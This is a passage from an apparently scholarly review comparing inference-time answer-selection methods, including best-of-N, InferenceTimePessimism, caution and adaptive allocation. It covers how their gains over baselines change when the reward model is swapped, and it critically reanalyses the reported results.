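| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 |

Math-Shepherd was one of the weak scorers in Liu and colleagues' study. A method that uses it can still beat a single sample by a wide margin, but a single sample is a much easier baseline than best-of-N or majority voting with the same budget.

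Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates at each cut,

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in quality between a correct and an incorrect candidate and σ is the size of the scorer's random error. At Δ/σ = 1 this gives fewer than 3 candidates, at 2 about 8, and at 3 about 91. The formula marks the point where the best-scoring wrong candidate is expected to overtake a single correct one. That alone doesn't make search worse than a random pick, because with equal random errors the correct candidate still wins more often than any given wrong one. The losses of 4 to 5 points therefore suggest that the models' confidence actively favors some bad steps. Dalal and colleagues also infer the useful beam width from the accuracy results and don't measure Δ and σ separately, so the experiment illustrates the formula more than it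 tests it.

Gan and colleagues come closest to testing a change of reward model with a reasoning model. They applied best-of-N to answers from an 8B Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose single samples were correct 51.6% of the time on MATH-500. Best-of-N scored between 46.0% and 63.3% depending on the process reward model, so the choice of reward model determined whether it helped. The 51.6% baseline is oddly low, since a similar 7B model scores 92.4% in Liu and colleagues' tables, and a length limit may have cut many answers short. Gan and colleagues ran no tree search with this model. Liu and colleagues applied their best strategies to two distilled reasoning models, but the headline results give one figure for each model and don't compare reward models. Whether the reversal between search and best-of-N also occurs with reasoning models remains open.

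## Selection rules designed to resist reward hacking, under weak and strong reward models

Tree search gives the reward model more influence than best-of-N does. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces a selection rule that gives it less. The rule, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of selection. The paper compares it with best-of-N under four reward models. On grade-school math, the new rule won clearly with the weakest reward model and tied or lost with the strongest. Much of the win came from running best-of-N with a far larger pool of answers than suits a weak reward model.

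### Why accuracy rises and then falls with N

Best-of-N has only one setting, the pool size N, which does two jobs. It sets both the chance of finding a good answer and the exposure to the reward model's errors on rare answers. Huang and colleagues express this as a bound. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on answers that the policy model writes. Let C measure how rarely the policy model writes good answers. For example, C is 10 if the policy model solves a problem one time in ten and the ideal policy always solves it by giving those same answers. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most

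C/N + ε√N.

The first term is the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss from trusting the reward model on rare answers, and it grows with N. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so the best pool is larger when the reward model is more accurate. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √N, so the fall in accuracy is not just an artifact of a loose proof.

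In the GSM8K experiments, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew when a small reward model called OASST scored the answers. With some other pairings of reward model and policy model, accuracy kept improving. The score distributions for one GSM8K problem may explain why. On that problem, the strongest reward model, ARMO-RM, gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so best-of-N selects a correct answer once the pool is large enough.

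### How InferenceTimePessimism selects an answer

InferenceTimePessimism separates the two jobs. N sets how much computation to spend, and a second setting, β, sets how cautiously to treat high scores. For one prompt, it works like this:

1. The policy model writes N answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The method looks for a threshold λ. Each answer gets the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ. The right λ makes the weights average exactly 1.
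3. The method goes through the answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This is called rejection sampling.

An answer's weight is the factor by which selection multiplies its probability, so an answer with a weight of 3 comes out three times as often as the policy model would write it. The method can only estimate the threshold, because it has N answers rather than every answer the policy model might write. In the theory, step 3 uses a fresh set of answers, but in the experiments Huang and colleagues reused the first set and fell back on best-of-N when the method accepted no answers.

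These weights exactly maximize the average score minus β times the χ² divergence from the policy model's own distribution. The χ² divergence is half the average squared difference between an answer's weight and 1, so it penalizes large weights heavily. It also suits the way Huang and colleagues measure reward-model error, because if the squared error is small on ordinary answers, limiting the χ² divergence also limits the average error on selected answers. A more common penalty, the KL divergence, leads to weights that grow exponentially with the score. With this penalty, the guarantee below can fail whatever the value of β, and rejection sampling may need exponentially many answers.

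If scores lie between 0 and 1, the pessimistic rule's weights can't be much larger than 1/β, while best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by up to N. Suppose the policy model writes a certain wrong answer once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model gives it the top score. With 8,192 samples, best-of-N returns that answer 56% of the time. If β caps the weights at 20, the pessimistic rule returns it about 0.2% of the time, and a larger N doesn't change that.

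The cap has a cost when the top scores are right. Take again the invented pool of six solutions, three of which give the correct answer, 45. Reward model A gave its highest score to a wrong answer and reward model B to a correct one. If the six solutions stand for everything the policy model might write, these are the chances of returning 45:

| Selection rule | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
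| Best-of-N with a very large pool | 0% | 100% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.3 | 17% | 83% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Random pick | 50% | 50% |

A larger β moves the results in both columns toward those of a random pick, which helps with reward model A and hurts with reward model B. No single value of β beats best-of-N with both.

### What the guarantee covers

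Once N is somewhat larger than 1/β, InferenceTimePessimism falls short of the ideal by at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

again without constants and logarithms. N does not appear, so the bound holds however many samples are added. This is the sense in which more samples do no harm. The guarantee is a floor, as Huang and colleagues explain in a footnote. If the rule starts out doing better than the bound, its performance can still decline as N grows, but only down to the bound.

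The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. The loss is then proportional to ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee better than this in their framework. Even with the best N, best-of-N can only guarantee a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger when ε is small.

But the best β depends on the reward model's error, so it changes when the reward model does. The next table shows both bounds for C = 10 and two invented reward models, one with a tenth of the other's error. Lower values are better. Because the bounds leave out constants, comparisons between rows are only rough.

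| Rule and setting | Error ε = 0.02 | Error ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, N = 100 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-N, N = 464 | 0.45 | 0.065 |
| Best-of-N, N = 8,192 | above 1 (no guarantee) | 0.18 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.0063 | 0.19 | 0.070 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.00063 | 0.70 | 0.019 |

Each rule's best setting depends on the reward model. With β tuned for each reward model, the pessimistic rule has the best bound in both columns. Keeping a β tuned for the weaker reward model after switching to the stronger one gives a bound of 0.070, slightly worse than best-of-N with a well-chosen pool. Using a β tuned for the stronger reward model with the weaker one does more harm, raising the bound from 0.19 to 0.70.

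Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten, so the same β can have very different effects with two reward models whose scores are on different scales. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

### The advantage under four reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, 512 problems from MATH, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The reward models were OASST (1.4 billion parameters, based on Pythia), GEMMA-RM (2 billion), LLAMA-RM (3 billion) and ARMO-RM (8 billion, based on Llama 3). They generated about 20,000 answers for each prompt and drew 50 random pools from these. Their tables cover four policy models, but lack MATH results for one of them.

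The results are percent lifts in accuracy over a single sample from the policy model. These must be relative changes, since one of them is 133%. A lift of 10% for a policy model that solves 40% of the problems would be four percentage points. Subtracting the lift of best-of-N from that of the pessimistic rule gives the advantage, in the same relative units. These are the advantages for Phi-3-Mini, a policy model with 3.8 billion parameters:

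| Task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +6.5 ± 1.5 | +1.5 ± 1.4 | −0.1 ± 1.3 | −0.7 ± 1.3 |
| MMLU | +4.9 ± 7.3 | +6.7 ± 8.0 | −0.9 ± 8.2 | +4.9 ± 8.5 |
| MATH | +0.1 ± 5.5 | +3.0 ± 5.9 | −0.3 ± 6.1 | +5.0 ± 5.8 |

The margins combine the two published standard errors as if the results were independent. Both rules were tested on the same problems, so a paired analysis would probably give smaller margins.

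On GSM8K, the pessimistic rule's advantage over best-of-N shrinks as the reward model improves. With OASST, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single sample, while the pessimistic rule was 0.9% more accurate. With LLAMA-RM and ARMO-RM, both rules gained 12 to 13%, and the small differences between them could easily be chance. A study that tested only OASST would have reported a clear win for the pessimistic rule and missed the tie under ARMO-RM.

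On MATH, weaker reward models did not consistently give the pessimistic rule a larger advantage. OASST was again the weakest, yet the advantage with it was close to zero. The largest advantage came with ARMO-RM, which was the second-best reward model on this task, well behind LLAMA-RM. The error margins for all the MATH advantages include zero, so the results don't establish that stronger reward models give a larger advantage either. One possible explanation for the OASST result is that a weak reward model doesn't always lead best-of-N to bad answers. Best-of-N with OASST was still 3.3% better than a single sample on MATH, so the pessimistic rule had no loss to repair.

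The other three policy models give a more dramatic picture:

| Policy model and task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | +3.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Phi-3-Small, MMLU | +1.5 | +1.9 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Phi-3-Small, MATH | +2.9 | +4.7 | +0.2 | +4.3 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | +16.3 | +3.0 | −1.0 | −10.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | +3.0 | +1.9 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
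| Mistral-7B, MATH | +30.5 | −1.3 | −3.6 | −10.7 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | +9.6 | +2.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 0.0 | +1.3 | +2.4 | −6.0 |

For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the pessimistic rule wins by 16.3 with OASST but loses by 10.5 with ARMO-RM. Both differences are more than four standard errors from zero. The change between the two reward models is 26.8, with a standard error of about 3.6. This is strong evidence that the rule's advantage depends on the reward model, at least with the settings Huang and colleagues used.

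Across both tables, the pessimistic rule wins ten of eleven comparisons with OASST, ten with GEMMA-RM, four with LLAMA-RM and four with ARMO-RM. Only six of the 44 differences exceed two standard errors: the four GSM8K results with OASST, the MATH result for Mistral with OASST, and the rule's loss for Mistral on GSM8K with ARMO-RM. The four reward models differ in size, base model and training data simultaneously, so these results don't show which of these factors matters.

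### A tuned β against a fixed N

In these comparisons, Huang and colleagues used the best β they found for the pessimistic rule but kept best-of-N at N = 2¹³, or 8,192. They don't mention choosing β on a separate set of problems. With a reward model like OASST, best-of-N accuracy peaks at a much smaller N, so 8,192 is a very poor choice.

The published figures allow a simple check of how much this matters. Suppose best-of-N may also be tuned, but only between N = 1 and N = 8,192. At N = 1 it is the same as a single sample, so its lift is zero. Here is what happens to the advantage on GSM8K with OASST:

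| Policy model | Advantage over N = 8,192 | Advantage over the better of N = 1 and N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +6.5 | +0.9 |
| Phi-3-Small | +3.3 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +16.3 | +4.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | +9.6 | +5.2 |

Even this crude tuning removes about half to nine tenths of the advantage. A pool size between the two would do better, because accuracy with OASST rises above the single-sample level before falling. The right-hand column is therefore an upper limit on the remaining advantage. Huang and colleagues say that properly tuned best-of-N performs about as well as their rule. Yu and colleagues note that the rule struggles to beat best-of-N with the best choice of N for most combinations of policy and reward model.

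Tuning β could also have hidden losses. As β shrinks, the pessimistic rule turns into best-of-N, so if the search had included very small values of β, its best result could never have been worse than best-of-N's on the same problems. The 10.5% loss with ARMO-RM suggests that the search stopped well short of such values. With a wider search, Huang and colleagues might have reported a tie instead of a reversal, even though the rule was the same.

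Their comparison is still relevant for someone who has to choose N without labeled problems. They argue that β is easier to set, because the pessimistic rule's performance declined less with large pools across a range of β values. But they also found that avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning β, and any labeled problems available for that could be used to tune N instead.

Khalaf and colleagues use a procedure called HedgeTune to find the best setting of a selection rule, and they report that rules tuned this way significantly outperform standard best-of-N. One of these rules, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and then picks the top scorer. If best-of-N is left untuned in such a comparison, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the new rule or from the tuning.

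### The case for best-of-N

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that best-of-N is better than the earlier theory suggested. Block also co-wrote the InferenceTimePessimism paper, so he is partly revising his own work. They say in the introduction that optimally tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the pessimistic rule in practice, either by getting better results or by needing fewer samples.

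Huang and colleagues' tables support this claim for the two stronger reward models, where best-of-N was ahead in most comparisons even without tuning. The tables aren't enough to test the claim for OASST and GEMMA-RM, because that would require best-of-N's results at its best N. Huang and colleagues themselves describe the two methods as similar, which is a weaker claim than "mostly outperformed."

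Sriraman and Block's main contribution is a proof that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that best-of-N is suboptimal, because the two papers make different assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate against a random answer from the policy model |
| Reward-model error | Squared difference between score and true reward | Share of answer pairs ranked differently |
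| Distance between the ideal policy and the actual one | χ² divergence | Probability in excess of M times the actual policy's |

The change of goal from average reward to win rate matters most. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a true reward of 100, and all the others are between 0 and 1. A rule that misses that answer loses nearly 100 units of average reward. But if it returns an answer better than 95% of the others, it loses only about five points of win rate. The earlier proof against best-of-N relied on such rare answers, which have little effect on win rate.

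Sriraman and Block consider win rate more realistic than average true reward for open-ended tasks such as dialogue or creative writing. People usually judge these answers by comparing two at a time, and developers train reward models on those comparisons. Nobody observes a numerical true reward, so its average may not mean much. Their measure of reward-model error also ignores the scale of the scores, just as best-of-N does. Their argument seems right for chatbots but less convincing where a rare outcome is much better or worse than the rest, because a win rate counts a narrow win the same as a huge one.

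The two papers agree on tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong. Win rate is then one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so both papers measure the same thing, and both predict that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. GSM8K, MATH and MMLU are all tasks of this kind, so the theory gives no reason to expect a large advantage for the pessimistic rule there. Huang and colleagues also tested an open-ended benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but with 128 prompts and five repetitions, the results were too noisy to separate the two rules. The tasks on which their theory predicts a large benefit therefore remain almost untested.

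In Sriraman and Block's analysis, best-of-N still declines with large pools, because one term in their bound is the pool size, N, times the reward model's ranking error. In a common special case, the best N is proportional to one over the square root of that error. The best N would then be ten times as large for a reward model with a hundredth of the error, so their proof doesn't support using the same N for every reward model.

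They also propose a simpler way to prevent the decline, which is to draw N answers, keep the top N/M by score, and return one of these at random. With N = 8,192 and M = 16, the rule picks randomly from the top 512. Drawing more answers locates the top sixteenth more precisely but doesn't make the selection more extreme. They prove that this rule is also close to optimal for win rate, and that in some constructed cases the χ² rule does worse by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β. M still needs tuning, but it has the same meaning for every reward model, so this rule is easier to transfer to a different reward model than InferenceTimePessimism.

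### Choosing the rule from the scores

Neither rule wins with every reward model, so Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between them automatically for each prompt. They retested best-of-N and the pessimistic rule with the same four reward models and three policy models, using pools of up to 1,024 answers. They also tested soft best-of-N, which picks answers at random with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost accuracy as the pool grew, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early.

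Hsu and colleagues' own method uses roughly the top √N scores to estimate how closely the highest scores bunch near the maximum possible score. If few answers come near the maximum, it behaves like soft best-of-N, on the theory that high scorers are rare and worth finding. If many do, it moves toward the pessimistic rule. They found that it beat every other rule on MATH with Mistral-7B and GEMMA-RM. It only matched best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and LLAMA-RM, and it ended up close to the pessimistic rule on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and GEMMA-RM.

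These results confirm that the better rule varies with the reward model, but the retest may understate how well the pessimistic rule performs. Hsu and colleagues omit the threshold λ and make each weight proportional to the score plus a positive constant, so every answer keeps some chance of selection. Their formula matches the original method only when β is at least as large as the average score. Under this formula, the top answer for reward model A in the invented pool could never have more than a 32% chance of selection, while the original rule reaches 100% when β is small. If the experiments used the formula as written, it partly caused the early leveling-off.

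The adaptive method can also respond only to a limited extent when the reward model changes. In the math and multiple-choice experiments, Hsu and colleagues set its switching point at the median across prompts, so roughly half of the prompts fall on the optimistic side however good or bad the reward model is. The shape of the scores also doesn't show whether the highest-scoring answers are correct. Many scores near the maximum could mean that the reward model is easy to fool, or that the problem is easy and most of the answers are right.

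### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism treats all rare answers with the same suspicion. Yu and colleagues, again including Block, object that some unusual answers are really better and that only some of them exploit the reward model. Their method, caution, is the penalty mentioned earlier, based on how badly a small network predicts the reward model's internal activations. It selects the answer with the highest value of

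score − λ × (prediction error)².

(This λ is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the threshold above.) The small network imitates the output of the reward model's tenth layer. Yu and colleagues trained it without labels on up to 5,000 examples, using answers that the policy model wrote to GSM8K training problems. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have encouraged exploration by rewarding agents for reaching states on which such a network makes large errors. Caution penalizes large errors instead.

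The main results use one policy model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and one reward model, OASST. The third benchmark is BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. For each rule, the table gives the best accuracy at any pool size up to 512 and the accuracy at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
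| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K with 512 answers, caution raises the accuracy of best-of-N from 71.5% to 81.1%. When each method uses its best pool size, the gain is 3.3 points instead of 9.6. Yu and colleagues also highlight a 15.5% improvement over best-of-N, but this compares caution at its best pool size with best-of-N at 512 answers, so only caution's pool size is tuned. The 3.3-point gain is larger than the reported margins of error, but these come from three repetitions of the sampling and don't include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

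Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. On GSM8K at N = 512, adding the reward model's score to the penalty improves accuracy by only 0.8 points, and on the other two benchmarks it makes the results worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone reaches 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model fails badly on these unfamiliar tasks, while the penalty still favors answers that look normal.

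The answer format is part of what looks normal. The prompt asked for the final answer after a special marker, and the policy model usually did so. In the examples that Yu and colleagues show, the reward model gave high scores to long answers that ignored the format, and the penalty lowered those scores. They say that on easier problems most answers contain the right result, and that the penalty helps there by filtering out badly formatted ones.

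Format may also explain some strangely low scores. Many questions in BIG-Bench Hard offer only a few options, so random guessing should do much better than 1.7%. On MATH-500, no rule exceeded 13.6%, although majority voting with a smaller Llama model reached 39.0% in Liu and colleagues' study. The grader probably rejected many answers because of their format. If so, caution's gains partly reflect better formatting, and the penalty would help less with a reward model that already preferred the required format.

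Yu and colleagues don't include majority voting, which would have been a useful baseline because it also favors what the policy model typically produces. In an appendix, they compare caution with χ² regularization, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson on GSM8K, and find caution the most robust to large pools. Adding the caution penalty to each of the other rules made them about as stable as the penalty alone.

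### The missing swap, and what it would take

Yu and colleagues do not test caution with a second reward model. Their first figure includes two others, Skywork models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, but only with ordinary best-of-N. Accuracy rises and then falls with all three reward models, so caution might help with the Skywork models too. In the appendices, they vary the strength of the penalty, the design of the small network and the number of layers, always with the same reward model.

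Yu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both report results for an "OASST" reward model, but the first is based on DeBERTa and the second on Pythia, so the two sets of results can't be combined as evidence about one reward model.

Switching reward models would first require retraining the small network, since another reward model's activations have different meanings and often a different size. The network may also need to imitate a different layer. In a small test with 100 problems, accuracy at the largest pool size rose from 77% when the network imitated the second layer to 84% when it imitated the tenth, but in a deeper reward model the tenth layer is proportionally closer to the input. Yu and colleagues also rescale scores and penalties to have the same average and spread, using statistics that need recalculating for each reward model.

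Yu and colleagues' theory implies that the strength of the penalty, λ, needs retuning too. They assume that the reward model errs only on unfamiliar features, and prove that caution then beats best-of-N if λ is proportional to the size of the reward model's response to those features. A reward model that responds to them less therefore needs a smaller penalty. Caution could fail after a swap if the new reward model overrates ordinary answers, because that would violate the assumption and no penalty for unfamiliarity would correct it.

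With 512 answers on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 72.5% at λ = 0.2 to 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The paper gives the λ used in its experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, and its main result of 81.1% fits only 0.8. The table of settings also describes λ = 1 as using the penalty alone, but in the formula above, λ = 1 gives the score and the penalty equal weight. The tables make more sense if the score has a weight of 1 − λ. Anyone repeating the experiment with another reward model would need to resolve this first, because with that weighting, λ = 0.8 makes the penalty four times as strong as the score, while in the formula as written it makes the penalty slightly weaker than the score.

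For each reward model, both λ for caution and the pool size for best-of-N should be tuned on problems outside the test set. Retuning only λ while leaving best-of-N at 512 answers would repeat the imbalance in the InferenceTimePessimism comparison. With a very good reward model, the best λ might be close to zero. Caution would then select almost the same answers as best-of-N, so the loss of its advantage would not mean the method had failed.

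## Methods that allocate samples and are graded by the reward they maximize

Best-of-N gives every prompt the same number of samples and starts every sample from scratch. This can waste computation, because some prompts gain little from more samples and some openings lead to better answers than others. Scaling-law guided search shifts samples toward promising openings, while adaptive best-of-N allocation shifts them toward prompts whose answers can still improve. Both studies tried more than one reward model, and the gains mostly persisted, but in each case the reward model that selected the answers also graded them.

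### Scaling-law guided search

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* introduces a method that looks for the opening, defined as the first 100 tokens of an answer, whose continuations will include the highest score. With N samples for one problem, it works like this:

1. The policy model writes m complete answers, and the method keeps the openings of the K answers with the highest scores.
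2. The policy model writes m continuations of each kept opening, and the reward model scores them.
3. For each opening, the method fits a normal curve to roughly the top fifth of the scores. The curve's mean μ and standard deviation σ predict the best score in a sample of size N as μ + σM_N, where M_N is again the expected highest of N standard normal draws.
4. The remaining samples all go to the opening with the highest prediction.

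For N = 1,000, the developers set m = 65 and K = 8, so choosing the opening uses more than half the budget.

The prediction can favor an opening with a lower average score. Suppose continuations of one opening have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of another have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The predicted best score among 64 continuations is 2.34 for the first opening and 1.67 for the second. When the developers chose openings by average score instead, total reward on 30 problems fell from 91.2 to 61.5.

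Choosing the opening separately helps because best-of-N needs a single answer that happens to have both a good opening and a good continuation. In a toy case, let the score be the sum of two independent normal variables, one for the opening and one for the continuation, each with standard deviation 1. Best-of-1,000 then averages about 4.6. Choosing the best of eight random openings and then sampling continuations from it reaches about 4.5 at most, which is no improvement. Taking the eight openings from a first round of 65 answers, as in step 1, raises the limit to about 5.2. The developers prove an advantage over best-of-N in this kind of setting for large enough N, but their proof leaves out step 1, which seems to matter most at the budgets they used.

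### The gain under two related scorers

The main experiments used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, two policy models and three sets of competition problems. The measure was total reward, the sum over all problems of the highest score obtained. On AIME 2024 with 1,000 samples per problem, the search raised total reward from 92.9 to 120.2 for a 1B Llama model and from 247.1 to 256.0 for a 7B Qwen model. (The paper also gives 337.9 as the best-of-N total for the same 7B setup, so one of these figures probably belongs to another problem set.)

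These gains are 0.91 and 0.30 points per problem. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained the scorer on pairs of answers so that a difference in scores represents the log-odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. A difference of 0.91 corresponds to a predicted 71% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and 0.30 to a 57% chance.

A predicted preference between two answers to a competition problem means little if both are wrong. In the comparison of seven process reward models, the same 1B model solved only three of these 30 problems, even with its best search strategy. Much of its gain in reward may therefore come from replacing one wrong answer with another that scores higher.

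For their robustness check, the developers switched to the 8B Qwen-based reward model from the same series and tested only the 1B policy model on AIME 2024. The search kept its advantage, which they call significant and show as a curve without stating its size. They conclude that the gains are "intrinsic to the search dynamics" and do not come from a particular reward-model architecture.

This conclusion is too broad for the swap they made. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper describes training both scorers with the same objective on the same 26 million preference pairs, so their training differs only in the base model. Any bias in the shared data could affect both, even though the scorers differ in quality, averaging 85.8 and 79.3 across seven reward-model benchmarks.

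The developers also checked the normal-curve assumption, but only on scores from the Llama-based scorer. The full distributions were often lopsided or had several peaks, though the normal curve fit their upper tails well. The successful swap suggests the fit is good enough for the Qwen-based scorer too, at least on these problems.

### Adaptive best-of-N allocation

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) divides a sample budget among prompts. In the paper's example, a sample succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on another. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with at least one success is 1.72. If each prompt gets ten samples and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt has no success yet, the expected number rises to 1.87.

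Real reward models give graded scores, so the method has to estimate what more samples would bring. In the main experiments, a batch has five prompts and an average budget of 120 samples per prompt:

1. Each prompt gets 90 samples, which leaves 150.
2. For each prompt, the method smooths the 90 scores into a continuous distribution. It draws simulated scores from this distribution to estimate how much the best score would rise with one more sample, two more, and so on.
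3. It assigns the remaining samples one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest expected gain. This greedy rule is optimal if the estimates are right, because each extra sample adds less to the expected maximum than the one before.

The policy model then generates all the extra answers in parallel, so the method needs only two rounds of generation. Each prompt gets 90 to 240 samples in total.

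Raman and colleagues tested four policy models with three reward models on 50 batches from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for chatbots. Their main measure is the batch win rate, the probability that the five highest scores add up to more than they would with 120 samples for every prompt. A tie counts as half a win, so 0.50 means no advantage. The table gives the median win rate over the 50 batches and, in parentheses, the share of batches above 0.50:

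| Policy model | RM-Mistral-7B | FsfairX (Llama 3) | ArmoRM (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 (94%) | 0.58 (92%) | 0.59 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.60 (100%) | 0.62 (98%) | 0.54 (78%) |
| Gemma-7B | 0.56 (76%) | 0.55 (92%) | 0.56 (86%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.58 (92%) | 0.59 (96%) | 0.59 (92%) |

Some batches may have reached 0.70 by chance. Each batch's win rate comes from 100 runs, so its standard error is about 0.05 if the runs are independent. If every batch had a true win rate of 0.54, about 79% of the measured rates would exceed 0.50, and at 0.58 about 95% would. The shares in the table are mostly close to these percentages, so the true win rate may hardly differ between batches. The medians have standard errors of only about 0.01, so chance probably doesn't explain Qwen's drop from 0.62 to 0.54.

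The estimates in step 2 matter. A simpler adaptive rule that assigned the extra samples in proportion to the spread of each prompt's scores did no better than equal allocation under any of the three reward models. The best way to estimate the distribution varied. With FsfairX as the reward model, fitting a single normal curve lowered the win rate from 0.62 to 0.53 for Qwen but raised it from 0.58 to 0.61 for Mistral.

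### The pair that lost its gain

Every pair kept its gain on AlpacaEval. Raman and colleagues also tested two other sets of prompts. On one of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen with ArmoRM had a median win rate of only 0.49, and only 38% of batches were above 0.50. The other eleven pairs had medians between 0.53 and 0.61.

The problem came from pairing ArmoRM with Qwen. On the same prompts, ArmoRM gave win rates of 0.57 to 0.61 with the other policy models, and Qwen reached 0.54 and 0.56 with the other reward models. Raman and colleagues found that ArmoRM's scores for Qwen's answers were usually skewed to the left, with most answers near the top and a long tail of bad ones. When scores are skewed this way, more samples add little for any prompt, so an equal split is already close to optimal.

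This explanation is plausible but rests mainly on one pair. It doesn't explain why Gemma with ArmoRM had a win rate of only 0.51 on AlpacaEval with a budget of 80 samples per prompt, since the skew for Gemma differed little between reward models. A direct test would be to stretch the top of ArmoRM's scale, which would remove the left skew without changing the order of any answers. If the explanation is right, the gain should return.

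The failure does not show up in the study's other main measure, which estimates the largest equally allocated budget the adaptive method can compete with. For most pairs, that budget is at least 20% larger than the method's own. On AlpacaEval, Qwen with ArmoRM has the lowest win rate of the twelve pairs but the highest value on this measure. When scores cluster near the top, a larger budget barely improves the results of equal allocation, so the adaptive method still matches them much of the time.

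### Reward as both target and grade

If the same reward model is used to select and grade answers, replacing it changes both what the method maximizes and how its results are measured. Suppose the replacement were a program that counts words. Scaling-law guided search would look for openings that lead to very long answers, and adaptive allocation would give more samples to prompts where a longer answer still seemed likely. Both could beat best-of-N by word count and so appear robust to the change of scorer.

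A gain that persists under a different reward model therefore shows that the method can find high scores in score distributions of different shapes. This is a useful result about optimization, because both methods depend on predicting those distributions and could fail if the predictions were bad. But it does not show that the answers improved. In the earlier Gaussian model, an extra point of score corresponded to only about half a point of true reward at ρ = 0.7 and a sixth of a point at ρ = 0.4.

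The exchange rate could be worse for scaling-law guided search than for best-of-N. If the reward model overrates an opening, the search commits all its remaining samples to that opening, whereas best-of-N keeps drawing new ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports a similar problem with verifier-guided search, which beat repeated sampling when samples were few but fell behind as their number grew. This happened both with process reward models and with scorers trained on final outcomes, and the paper attributes it to verifier failures. If the verifier's own scores were used for grading, answers it overrated would count as successes.

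Adaptive allocation has a different weakness. A large gain on one prompt can outweigh small losses on several others when scores are added up. Raman and colleagues also measured how often the method does at least as well as equal allocation on an individual prompt, and the median was only 0.51 or 0.52 for every pair on AlpacaEval.

Part of this follows from the sample counts alone. If ties are negligible, the best of A samples beats the best of 120 independent ones with probability A/(A + 120), whatever the reward model. Giving one prompt 240 samples and the other four 90 each, without looking at any scores, would produce win probabilities of 67% and 43%, which average 48% across the five prompts. The method's win rate stays above 50% because it can give a prompt more samples when its first 90 are unlucky. Still, the typical prompt hardly benefits according to the reward model's ranking.

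The batch win rate also rises with batch size, from 0.56 with three prompts to 0.74 with twenty for Qwen with RM-Mistral-7B. Larger batches give the method more freedom to move samples between prompts, but they also average out random variation, so the method would win more often even if the average gain per prompt stayed the same. The higher win rate therefore doesn't show that the answers improved more.

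### What accuracy or human judgment would add

Neither study reports accuracy or human ratings. This is surprising for scaling-law guided search, because all three problem sets have known answers. Checking the returned solutions would take no extra samples and would show whether the additional 27 points of reward came with more correct answers. The AIME sets have 30 problems each and the third set has 40, so the developers would need to combine the sets and repeat the runs to detect a small difference.

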